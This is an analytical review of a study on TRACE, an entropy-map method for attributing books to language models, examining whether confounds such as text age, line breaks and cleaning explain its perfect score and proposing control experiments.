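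The perfect score may partly reflect the age of the human books. Shetty and colleagues don't give dates for the ten authors in their test, but most Project Gutenberg books are old, and Greco and colleagues chose their human comparison books from the 19th and 20th centuries. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so older spelling, punctuation and sentence structure could change where its predictions are uncertain. The models that wrote the machine books had a historical setting and old passages to follow, which should have narrowed the gap. But the prompts also told each model to write in its own style, and modern novels with historical settings are rarely written in the style of the period.

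No experiment has measured how a book's age affects its entropy map. The closest evidence comes from changing the language. When Greco and colleagues used Italian books as references, Italian books in new genres stayed close to them, but Spanish books by the same models fell in a clearly separate region. TRACE's cross-language attribution scores were mostly close to zero. The maps therefore depend on a text's language as well as its author, and sometimes far more on the language. This shows only that an effect of age is plausible, because two centuries of change in English is a much smaller shift than going from Italian to Spanish.

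Line breaks alone can change a detector's verdict, as the experiments on scientific abstracts showed, and GPT-2's tokenizer keeps them. If the human files had a line break every dozen words or so, as many plain-text files do, many breaks would fall in the middle of a sentence. GPT-2 might process these as paragraph endings and predict the next word with less certainty.

By a rough calculation, about 12% of the dots on the map would involve a line break. With a break every twelve words, or about 16 tokens, one token in 17 would be a line break, and each break belongs to two pairs. The Jensen–Shannon version had thresholds between 0.93 and 0.95. If these figures are one minus the distance, a threshold of 0.94 allows a distance of 0.06. Moving 0.7% of the dots into an otherwise empty part of the map would exceed that. In practice, many of the displaced dots would land among others and change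 the map less. But the matching is strict enough that a formatting difference is a serious possible explanation for the perfect score.

Page numbers, footnotes, scanning errors and symbols that mark italics could have similar effects if they were in the human files.

The rank version's failure is some evidence against this explanation. A line break in the middle of a sentence is an unlikely token, so it should have disturbed the rank maps too, yet the rank version matched most human books to a model. But it also accepted most books by unseen models, so its threshold may have been too loose for the disturbance to change the result.

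Shetty and colleagues cleaned the machine books by removing material that included leftover markers such as "END", 1,500 tokens from each end, and all characters outside the basic English set, which excludes curly quotation marks and long dashes. If the program deleted these characters without replacing them, "don't" with a curly apostrophe would become "dont", and the words on either side of a long dash would run together. Many machine books would then share damage that untreated human books lack.

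The paper describes this cleaning only for the machine books. It doesn't say how the human books were prepared, though they may well have gone through the same program. The quickest way to find out would be to look for a script for the human books at the address the paper gives for its data and code.

The machine books came from prompts for a "novel" in every genre, including business, law and politics. A human Gutenberg book on law is more likely to be a treatise. Shetty and colleagues don't list the genres of the human test books, so some may have been non-fiction with no close counterpart among the machine books.

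**Length** is a weaker candidate for what the perfect score measured. The human books in the perplexity comparison averaged 88,000 words, well above the machine average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's books were just as long. The entropy version's attribution scores also levelled off at about 10,000 tokens, so length beyond that should add little.

None of these explanations rules out a real difference in writing. Other texts provide good evidence that current assistants share a style. A shared style and a shared cleaning program would both lead TRACE to reject people and accept many unseen models, so we can't use the scores to tell these causes apart.

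### What the authors' own checks cover

Shetty and colleagues considered whether TRACE responds to subject matter. Books clustered by genre when they were plotted using embeddings, which represent meaning, but by model, even across genres, when they were plotted using entropy maps. This is good evidence that TRACE doesn't mainly detect subject matter.

Genre still affected the scores somewhat. With many references, norm-mean fell from 0.96 on familiar genres to 0.82 on new ones. With few references, it fell from 0.67 to 0.49. All of these books came from the same models and process, so the test covers only one of the ways the human books differed.

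They also replaced GPT-2 with two newer models of about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and reported similar performance in most settings. The table shows norm-mean's scores on unseen models and on familiar genres.

| Scoring model | Familiar genres, few references | Familiar genres, many references | Unseen models, few references | Unseen models, many references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
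| GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The scores are close where TRACE has many references for a known model and vary widely elsewhere, partly because each average covers only three splits. OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 have no results on human books. Even a perfect score with all three models would not rule out the confounds, since any language model that can process line breaks and old spelling might respond to them.

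The comparison with Gemma 3 also addresses the worry that the scoring model might have memorised the Gutenberg books. According to Shetty and colleagues, GPT-2 was not trained on the Gutenberg collection, whereas Gemma 3 probably was. GPT-2's perplexity of 31.4 on the human texts supports the claim about GPT-2, because a model that had memorised the books would have a much lower perplexity on them. GPT-2 may have memorised a few famous passages, but memorisation is unlikely to explain the rejection of whole books.

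The limitations that Shetty and colleagues list include the restriction to English, the lack of books by several authors, and the absence of tests with paraphrased text. They also suggest extending the work across time and human authors, the two areas where the perfect score most needs more evidence. They present the result as a sign that TRACE could work as a detector, which is a fair reading as long as nobody takes 1.00 to be the detector's accuracy.

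### Experiments that would settle the question

A useful test would be to run the entropy version on the 100 human books that Shetty and colleagues already had for their perplexity comparison. If these are by 100 different authors and the test produces no false positives, the upper limit on the false positive rate falls from 26% to 3%. This would address the small sample but leave every confound in place, since the books come from the same library.

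The confounds need separate controls, each of which changes one thing. The threshold should stay as it was in the original test.

| Control | Result if authorship explains the split | Result if the confound matters |
|---|---|---|
| Put the original human and machine books through one cleaning program, with line breaks, quotation marks and dashes treated alike | TRACE still rejects the human books | Some human books now match a model |
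| Give books by known models the layout of the human files | They still match their own models | TRACE rejects many of them |
| Replace the old human novels with recent ones, formatted identically | TRACE still rejects the human books | Some recent books match a model |
| Have the known models write new novels without summaries or Gutenberg passages | They still match their own models | TRACE rejects many of them |

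The recent books should all be novels, because that is what the models were asked to write, and they should be by many different writers and date from the years just before ChatGPT. If TRACE rejected old books and accepted recent ones when both were formatted identically, the books' age would be the most likely explanation.

Changing the layout of the machine books tests the effect of formatting most directly, because the words and the author stay the same. The test also needs a placebo edit, as in the experiments on scientific abstracts. If wrapping the lines of a Gemini book stopped TRACE from recognising it, TRACE's rejection of a human book would be very weak evidence of who wrote it.

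These controls would show what TRACE responds to, but they would still test rejection. To test detection, researchers would have to add maps of books by several dozen people to the references. A new book would then be classified as human if its nearest map belonged to a person and as machine-written if it belonged to a model. The test books should come from other people and from whole families of models with no references, to measure both error rates on unfamiliar authors. A book by Claude Sonnet would be an especially good test if every Claude model were removed from the references. The original method almost always classified such a book as "none of these", whereas the new one would have to group it with either the people or the other models.
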